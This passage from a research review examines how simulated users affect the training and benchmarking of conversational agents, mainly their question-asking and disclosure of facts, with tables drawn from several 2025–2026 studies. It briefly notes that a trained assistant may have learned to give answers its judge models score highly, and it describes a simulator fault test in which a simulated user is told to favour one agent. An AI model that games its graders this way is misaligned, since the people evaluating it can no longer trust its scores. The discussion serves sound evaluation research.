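In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a penalty. They trained an assistant to predict how the user would react to a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. When the reward covered only the quality of the result, every writing conversation ran to the limit of six turns. With a small penalty for the user's time and reading, the average fell to 4.9 turns, while the score for the finished document only dropped from 19.2 to 19.1 out of 100.

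Training doesn't always make an assistant ask more questions. Zeng and colleagues also trained a simpler assistant that didn't predict or revise. It submitted its first draft in every writing task and never used the user's feedback. When they pushed their own assistant to ask questions more often, its scores fell in mathematics, programming and writing. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent gathers information. These results all come from simulated users, and the team considers a study with people the most important next step.

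*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn to ask better questions from users who are harder to understand. A program took what a cooperative simulated user said and replaced each sentence, with a probability of up to 40%, with a note that it was inaudible. The simulated user believed it had been clear, and would repeat the information if asked. This method leaves the user's goals and knowledge unchanged, whereas an instruction to be vague might alter them.

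Under a standard training method, training an agent with simulated users who write garbled messages did not help. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, an agent trained with clear users succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear users and 41.2% of the time with the most garbled ones. An agent trained with the garbled users succeeded with them only 39.2% of the time. In a set of booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask questions five times as often after a garbled message, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points.

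Bao and colleagues found a method that worked. Their agent keeps a hidden note of what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. During training, a program compares turns from different conversations that had reached the same point. A turn gets extra credit if its conversation ended better, or succeeded sooner, than the others on average. On the booking tasks, a small model trained this way with users whose messages were garbled succeeded with such users 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the standard method. But a garbled message is much easier to handle than a reluctant client, because the agent can see that something is missing and only has to ask for it again.

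### Do the gains carry over to people?

The best evidence comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model, further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Judge models supplied the rewards.

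The team then tested each assistant with simulated users and with 283 people, who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred. The first three rows of the table give judge scores out of 100, and the last gives the share of choices that favoured the trained assistant over the untrained one.

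| Partner in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second model of real users, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model gained 20 points when tested with that model, 12 with the more realistic simulators and nothing measurable with people. Its result with people was 50.6%, with a margin of error of about four points, so it may have improved slightly. The other assistant clearly improved, and people preferred it to the first in 57.3% of choices.

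The 12 points in the middle rows are a reason to be cautious about testing a trained agent with an unfamiliar simulated user. The assistant seemed to have learned something general, but people didn't notice an improvement. This may be because the assistant learned to give responses that the judge models score highly, since the same models graded both the training and this test. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests trained agents with nine simulated users, acknowledges a related limit, that simulators from different model families may share the same biases. Nobody has yet tested its agents with people.

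Suh and colleagues replaced the model playing the user with newer and larger ones, but found no significant improvement in the resulting assistants on a benchmark of real user requests. Giving the model varied personalities and manners helped, though less than training it on real messages. The participants were choosing between drafts and had nothing to hide, so we can learn little from the study about how training affects disclosure.

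*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) comes closer to the conversations in τ-bench. The researchers used an automatic search to write personalities for simulated customers, keeping those that behaved most like the people in 495 recorded conversations. Some of these customers left the order number out of their first message or answered only one request at a time. They then trained one agent on successful conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the new ones. Thirty-six people had 239 chats with the two agents.

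| Result with people | Ordinary customers only | With more realistic customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The second agent did better on the first two measures but took longer. If each agent handled about half the chats, the seven-point difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. The study's design may also have favoured the second agent. To stop participants from disclosing everything at once, the interface showed them the facts of their case piece by piece and suggested what they might say next. They therefore disclosed those facts gradually, as some of the simulated customers in the second agent's training had done. Customers who know all the facts from the start might behave differently.

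People can also be more helpful than the simulated users they replace. In *UserRL* (2025), five computer science doctoral students played the user in two guessing games. They were instructed to judge the model's questions and answers without giving away the solution, but they sometimes dropped subtle hints. The trained models tended to do better with the students than with simulated users, but part of this improvement came from the hints rather than the training.

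## How can a simulated user and its case data be tested?

A benchmark builder can catch many of these faults before publishing a ranking. The easiest check is whether the simulated user follows its instructions, which requires no data from real people. Comparing it with transcripts of real users takes more work. The builder can then change the simulated user or the case file and score the agents again to see how much the ranking depends on these design choices. Only a trial with people can confirm that a score holds for people, but it can be fairly small.

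### Does the simulated user follow its own rule?

LexPilot provides one of the most careful checks of a disclosure rule. It covers 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 from each of 36 common types of dispute. For each judgment, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write two consultations of equal length, which legal experts corrected. One contains the facts that decided the dispute, and the other leaves some of them out. The agent must decide whether it knows enough to answer, ask for a missing detail, and predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plays the client, with instructions to answer factual questions, keep unrelated details back and say when its file doesn't contain the answer.

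To test this client, two legal experts wrote three questions for each of 72 cases and reused one of them after changing the file. For the dismissed warehouse worker and her written warning, the four probes might look like this:

- **Direct:** "Did the company ever give you a written warning?"
- **Indirect:** "Did you ever get a letter about being late?"
- **Broad:** "An employee's conduct can matter in a dismissal case. What about yours?"
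- **Fact removed:** the direct question again, after the experts have deleted the warning from her file.

The first two questions should lead the client to disclose the warning. The broad question should not, because it mentions a legal idea without asking for a particular fact. When the fact is removed, the client should say that she doesn't know. The experts agreed beforehand on what would count as a sufficient answer and which facts the agent was entitled to hear in reply to each question. They then put each question to a fresh copy of the conversation and rated the 288 replies in shuffled order.

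| Question | Appropriate answer | Revealed too much | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Indirect | 91.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Broad | – | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Fact removed | 93.1% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

These are good results, but each percentage comes from only 72 replies. The 5.6% for broad questions represents four replies, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. The rates are also per reply, not per interview. If each reply had an independent 4% chance of revealing too much, about 12% of three-question interviews and about 34% of ten-question interviews would contain a leak.

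LexPilot's client has no motive for hiding anything, but IELegal's may conceal unfavourable facts unless the lawyer asks directly. To test a client like this, a builder would need questions closer to the boundary between direct and indirect, such as "Was anyone hurt?" for the defendant who punched Zhou. The builder should also count wrongly withheld favourable, neutral and unfavourable facts separately, in case the instruction to conceal makes the client guarded about everything. DLawBench's test, in which annotators matched clients to their styles, doesn't check individual replies in this way.

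The same questions can test the judge model. LexPilot's judge, which decides whether an agent has asked a useful question, accepted 95.8% of the direct questions, 93.1% of the indirect ones and 5.6% of the broad ones. But 10 of the 136 direct and indirect questions it accepted got replies that were incomplete, incorrect or revealed too much. An agent can therefore get credit for a good question and still lack the fact when it predicts the verdict.

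Questions written by experts are tidier than those an agent asks, so someone also needs to read whole conversations. Barres and colleagues did this for τ²-bench. In each conversation, two annotators compared every message from the simulated customer with the general guidelines and the task's instructions. They also checked whether the customer used its software tools correctly and replied naturally and consistently.

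| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, inherited from τ-bench | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |
| Retail, inherited from τ-bench | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
| Telecom, new | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |

The original table lists three critical errors for telecom, although according to its caption there were none. The overall error rate was 40% in retail and 16% in telecom, a difference too large to put down to chance, but the drop in critical errors from six to three could be due to chance. Barres and colleagues credit the mock phone for the lower error rate, which is plausible, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

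This audit doesn't show when a simulated user's error helps the agent. Annotators label an error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise. A customer who gives an order number too early makes the task easier, so the annotators would record at most a benign error, even if the agent succeeded only because of it. An audit of disclosure should record whether each error helped or hindered the agent.

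### Does the simulated user resemble people?

A simulated client can follow an unrealistic rule perfectly, so the builder needs conversations with real users to check whether the rule is realistic.

For MirrorBench, Hathidara and colleagues took 795 such conversations from four public collections. A language model summarised each person's goal, tone and manner, and the simulated user played that person in a new conversation. The assistant followed the original transcript, so the real and simulated users received nearly the same replies. Three of the six measures compare how varied the real and simulated users' vocabularies are. For the other three, a judge model rates how similar the simulated user is to the person, picks which of the two seems more human, or checks the simulated user alone against a list of criteria.

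MirrorBench includes two controls for the judge. In one, the judge compares a human conversation with itself; in the other, it compares a simulated conversation with itself. Similarity should be close to 1, and each copy should win about half the time. A judge that fails these controls is unreliable, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is reliable. The controls cannot reveal the biases that Hathidara and colleagues want to expose, such as a preference for wordy or polite users, because two identical transcripts are equally wordy and polite.

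They also use the controls to rescale the simulated user's win rate $s$ against the person:

$$\frac{s - \mu_{\text{simulated}}}{\mu_{\text{human}} - \mu_{\text{simulated}}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average win rate in one of the controls. If both controls give the ideal 50%, the denominator is zero. The published formula then substitutes one millionth and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A simulated user that wins 51% of comparisons would score 1, and one that wins 49% would score 0. The raw win rate is more informative.

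Even the raw win rate must be interpreted with care. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, the simulated users played by Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the real people in more than half of comparisons in two of the collections. Since a simulation can't be more human than a real person, the win rate partly reflected the judge's own standard for human writing. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and was highest when GPT-4o was also the judge. Agreement with human raters was moderate to strong, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for the choice between two users.

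A simulated user can also sound human without acting like a particular person. In ClariQ, a collection of conversations about clarifying search requests, Claude 4 Sonnet won 62% of comparisons when given the full description of the person. When given only a short phrase naming the topic, it won 84%, but its similarity to the real person fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19.

MirrorBench deliberately ignores whether the assistant completes the task, and it doesn't measure what a user holds back. A simulated client who revealed everything in short, natural sentences could score very well. Because the assistant follows the original transcript, the test also can't show how the simulated user would react to a different agent.

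ConvApparel, a set of more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes, tests for such reactions by pairing shoppers with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. Meshi and Goldman describe two further tests. One compares real and simulated conversations on averages such as conversation length, words per message and how often shoppers reject a recommendation. The other uses a classifier trained to tell the two kinds apart. Simulated shoppers that drew on human conversations came much closer to the human averages than one that had only instructions, but the classifier still identified nearly all of their conversations as simulated.

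Some of the clues the classifier used to identify the simulated shoppers, such as flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking, may not affect whether an agent succeeds, which makes the classifier's success less worrying. Staying patient with a bad assistant is a more serious fault, because an agent can then treat the user badly without being penalized. The builder of a legal benchmark could run a similar test with a considerate lawyer and a brusque one. If people tell the brusque lawyer less and the simulated client tells both the same, the benchmark will undervalue a considerate manner. Meshi and Goldman leave open how realistic a simulated user has to be to train a good agent.

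Neither project can show what people chose not to mention, because their transcripts contain only what people wrote. To measure that, researchers need to know the facts beforehand. They could give participants a case file that includes the January warning, have the same agent interview participants and simulated clients, and record which question, if any, brought out each fact. Participants would still have less to lose than real clients, but the comparison would measure disclosure rather than style.

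A measure of realism also needs testing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran the same sessions with a normal simulated user and with one that had a known fault, and checked whether the score fell. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults, and a fourth, which includes the User-Sim Index, detected none. All four missed a simulated user told to favour one agent, a fault that could directly change a ranking of agents. The team's own set detected all ten, but that is less impressive because the team developed it in response to these gaps. A builder can use the same method by telling a copy of the simulated client to volunteer the warning at once. If the copy's score on a measure isn't lower, that measure can't detect oversharing.

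### Do the conclusions survive a change?

No simulated user will match people exactly, so the builder should check whether its faults affect the conclusions. The first step is to repeat the original test, because scores also vary by chance. LexPilot ran every test five times. The builder can then change one part of the test at a time and see whether the agents' ranking changes.

The easiest test is to have another company's model play the user with the same prompt. In τ-bench's shopping tasks, that change alone moved one agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. If the agents' ranking also changes, it depends on which model plays the user. A stable ranking is more credible, but Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement among simulators can't replace a check against human users. Models that all overshare may produce the same wrong ranking.

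Changing the disclosure rule tests the builder's assumptions more directly. Zhang and colleagues tested three agents with a client who answered the first relevant question vaguely and gave the full answer only if the agent followed up. Another client gave an incomplete or mistaken answer, then corrected it without prompting in the next message. Agents could still ask at most three questions.

The score measures how well the predicted verdicts agree with the court's. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes mistaking a dismissed claim for a supported one four times as heavily as an error of one step. The "No questions" column shows each agent's score when it predicted the verdict from the incomplete consultation alone.

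| Agent | No questions | Cooperative client | Delayed answer | Mistake, then correction | Complete consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.435 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.388 | 0.592 |

The three agents rank in the same order in every column, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are fairly robust to less cooperative clients. But Claude Opus 5 gained 0.087 from asking questions with the cooperative client, 0.047 with the one who delayed and 0.019 with the one who made a mistake. The corresponding gains for GPT-5.6 Sol were 0.051, 0.019 and 0.007. A single disruption therefore removed much of the benefit of the interview, partly because it used up one of only three rounds.

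This comparison is possible only because LexPilot includes an agent that guesses without asking questions, as every interview benchmark should. Averaged over the ten models in the full experiment, the score was 0.35 without questions, 0.39 after an interview and 0.51 with the complete consultation, so the interview closed only about a quarter of the gap. A reader who saw only the interview score might credit the agents' questioning with a result that came mostly from the client's opening account and the model's knowledge of similar cases.

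Asking questions can also lower an agent's score. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the same three agents conduct interviews that deliberately missed the important facts, and the agents scored about 0.05 lower than when they asked nothing. Interviews that recovered all the missing facts raised the scores to between 0.488 and 0.557, still about 0.1 below the result with the complete consultation. A builder who publishes these reference points lets readers see how much of an agent's score depends on what it asks.

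An agent may never ask the user for missing information. In MultiVerse, where the agent acts as a personal assistant, Yang and colleagues found that 29.5% of attempts at tasks with missing information ended without the agent consulting the user. Tests should also check whether an agent asks when nothing is missing. Half of LexPilot's consultations are complete, so an agent that always asks for more will be wrong about that half. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations but only 61% of the complete ones, so it often asked for details it didn't need.

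Guessing is especially useful for testing a case file that a language model has expanded. Suppose the warehouse worker's file has five facts from the source record and seven additions. An agent that sees only her first message lists what else it expects to be true, and correctly guesses one of the source facts and four of the additions. These figures are invented, but a gap like this across many cases would suggest that the additions are details any language model would expect. The builder could repeat the test with models from several companies. If the model related to the one that wrote the additions guesses best, agents built on that model probably have an unfair advantage.

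The builder should also calculate coverage separately for source facts and additions and check whether the agents rank differently on the two, as the two invented agents did on the worker's expanded file. The builder can also have a different model expand the same records. The source facts stay the same in both versions, so if the ranking changes by more than it does in repeated runs, the additions are affecting it.

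### Do people confirm the result?

Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating only part of the benchmark with people, using tasks that cover every domain and include both easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The builder can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain how to do this in social science, where researchers use language models to predict people's answers. Their methods work for any average, including an agent's success rate. One of them, prediction-powered inference, starts with the human result and adjusts it using the simulation:

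$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{same}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rest}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the agent's success rate with people on a random sample of cases, $\bar{f}_{\text{same}}$ is its rate with simulated users on the same cases, and $\bar{f}_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate with simulated users on the remaining cases. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the simulation gets.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,100 cases and the builder picks 100 at random for people to play. The figures are again invented:

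| Result on the 100 sampled cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Agent succeeds with both the person and the simulated user | 50 |
| Succeeds only with the person | 8 |
| Succeeds only with the simulated user | 22 |
| Fails with both | 20 |

The agent succeeds in 58% of these cases with people and in 72% with simulated users. On the other 1,000 cases, it succeeds with simulated users 70% of the time. The sample therefore seems slightly easier than the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is

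$$58 - (72 - 70) = 56\%.$$

We get the same answer by taking the 14-point overestimate found in the sample and subtracting it from 70%.

But giving the simulation full weight can make the estimate less precise. The human result alone has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 4.9 points. With $\lambda = 1$, the standard error rises to 5.5 points because the simulation predicts individual cases poorly and adds more noise than information. A weight of about 0.37 minimises the standard error. It gives an estimate of 57.3% with a standard error of 4.6 points, about as precise as a study with 114 people instead of 100.

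The correction uses 1,100 simulated conversations but is worth only 14 human ones. Such small gains are typical. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. Another project, on two large surveys, gained up to 14%. In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues put the cost of testing with simulated users at 3% of the cost of human evaluation. At that rate, 1,100 simulated conversations would cost as much as 33 human ones, more than twice what the correction is worth. The correction is worthwhile if the simulated runs already exist or if human participants are expensive, as they would be for legal interviews.

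The result is only as good as its assumptions:

- The builder must choose the human cases at random, or know each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Picking the most interesting cases would break the method. To cover easy and hard tasks, the builder can sample at random within each group.
- The simulated user must not have learned from the human conversations used for the correction.
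- The observations must be independent. If 20 people play five cases each, the calculation has to allow for the similarity between one person's conversations.
- The sample must be large enough for the estimated error to be stable. With a handful of cases, the correction could easily make the result worse.
- The agent and the method of grading must be the same in both sets of conversations.

The correction also removes only the difference between simulated users and the people who took part. If those people were role-playing from a script, the corrected figure is an estimate for other role-players, not for clients whose own cases are at stake.

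Hullman and colleagues explain that skipping the correction is risky even when the simulated user is right about most cases. Errors that look small on average can distort a comparison if they are more common on one side of it. They cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, but an analysis that relied on its labels had a bias of about 30%. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. On a benchmark, the simulated user might make more mistakes with an agent that asks open questions than with one that asks narrow ones. To compare two agents, the builder should have people talk to both and use those conversations to correct the estimated difference between the agents.

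### Why a realism prompt isn't a simple cure

If these checks show that a simulated user is too polite and talkative, the obvious remedy is to tell it to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tested such a prompt on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks from τ-bench. The prompt made GPT-5-mini reveal its information a little more gradually. It also told the simulated customer to ask for clarification and to show frustration after the agent made a mistake.

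| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Realism prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional or frustrated messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The customer became less polite, as intended, but also showed less emotion, despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall index fell by 6.3 points.

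The fall in the index somewhat overstates the damage. Most of the fall comes from the score for reactions to errors and from the calibration error. The reaction score depends partly on rare events. On the emotion measure, a drop from 1.3% of messages to 0.7% lowers the score by 30 points out of 100, although it amounts to only a few messages in a trial of this size. The larger calibration error is more worrying, although with only 50 tasks that figure is uncertain too. Zhou and colleagues call the trial a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting can never work.

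After changing a realism prompt to fix one behaviour, a builder has to recheck the simulator's other behaviours and the agents' scores. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to evaluate it. Otherwise, the builder may fit the prompt to one group of people and mistake the result for general realism.

### What a benchmark paper should publish

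- The full prompts and exact model versions for the simulated user, the judge and any model that wrote part of a case file.
- The source records, or a way to obtain them, and a label on every fact in the answer key that says whether it comes from the record.
- The simulated user's error rates on direct, indirect and broad questions and on questions about missing facts, with errors that help the agent listed separately from those that hinder it.
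- The results for an agent that asks nothing and for one that has all the facts.
- The agents' scores and ranking with at least two user models and two disclosure rules, along with the variation between repeated runs.
- Separate scores for source facts and additions, and for favourable, neutral and unfavourable facts.
- The results of a human trial, including who took part, how the builder chose the cases and whether the agents kept their order.
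- The transcripts, so that others can look for faults the builder missed.
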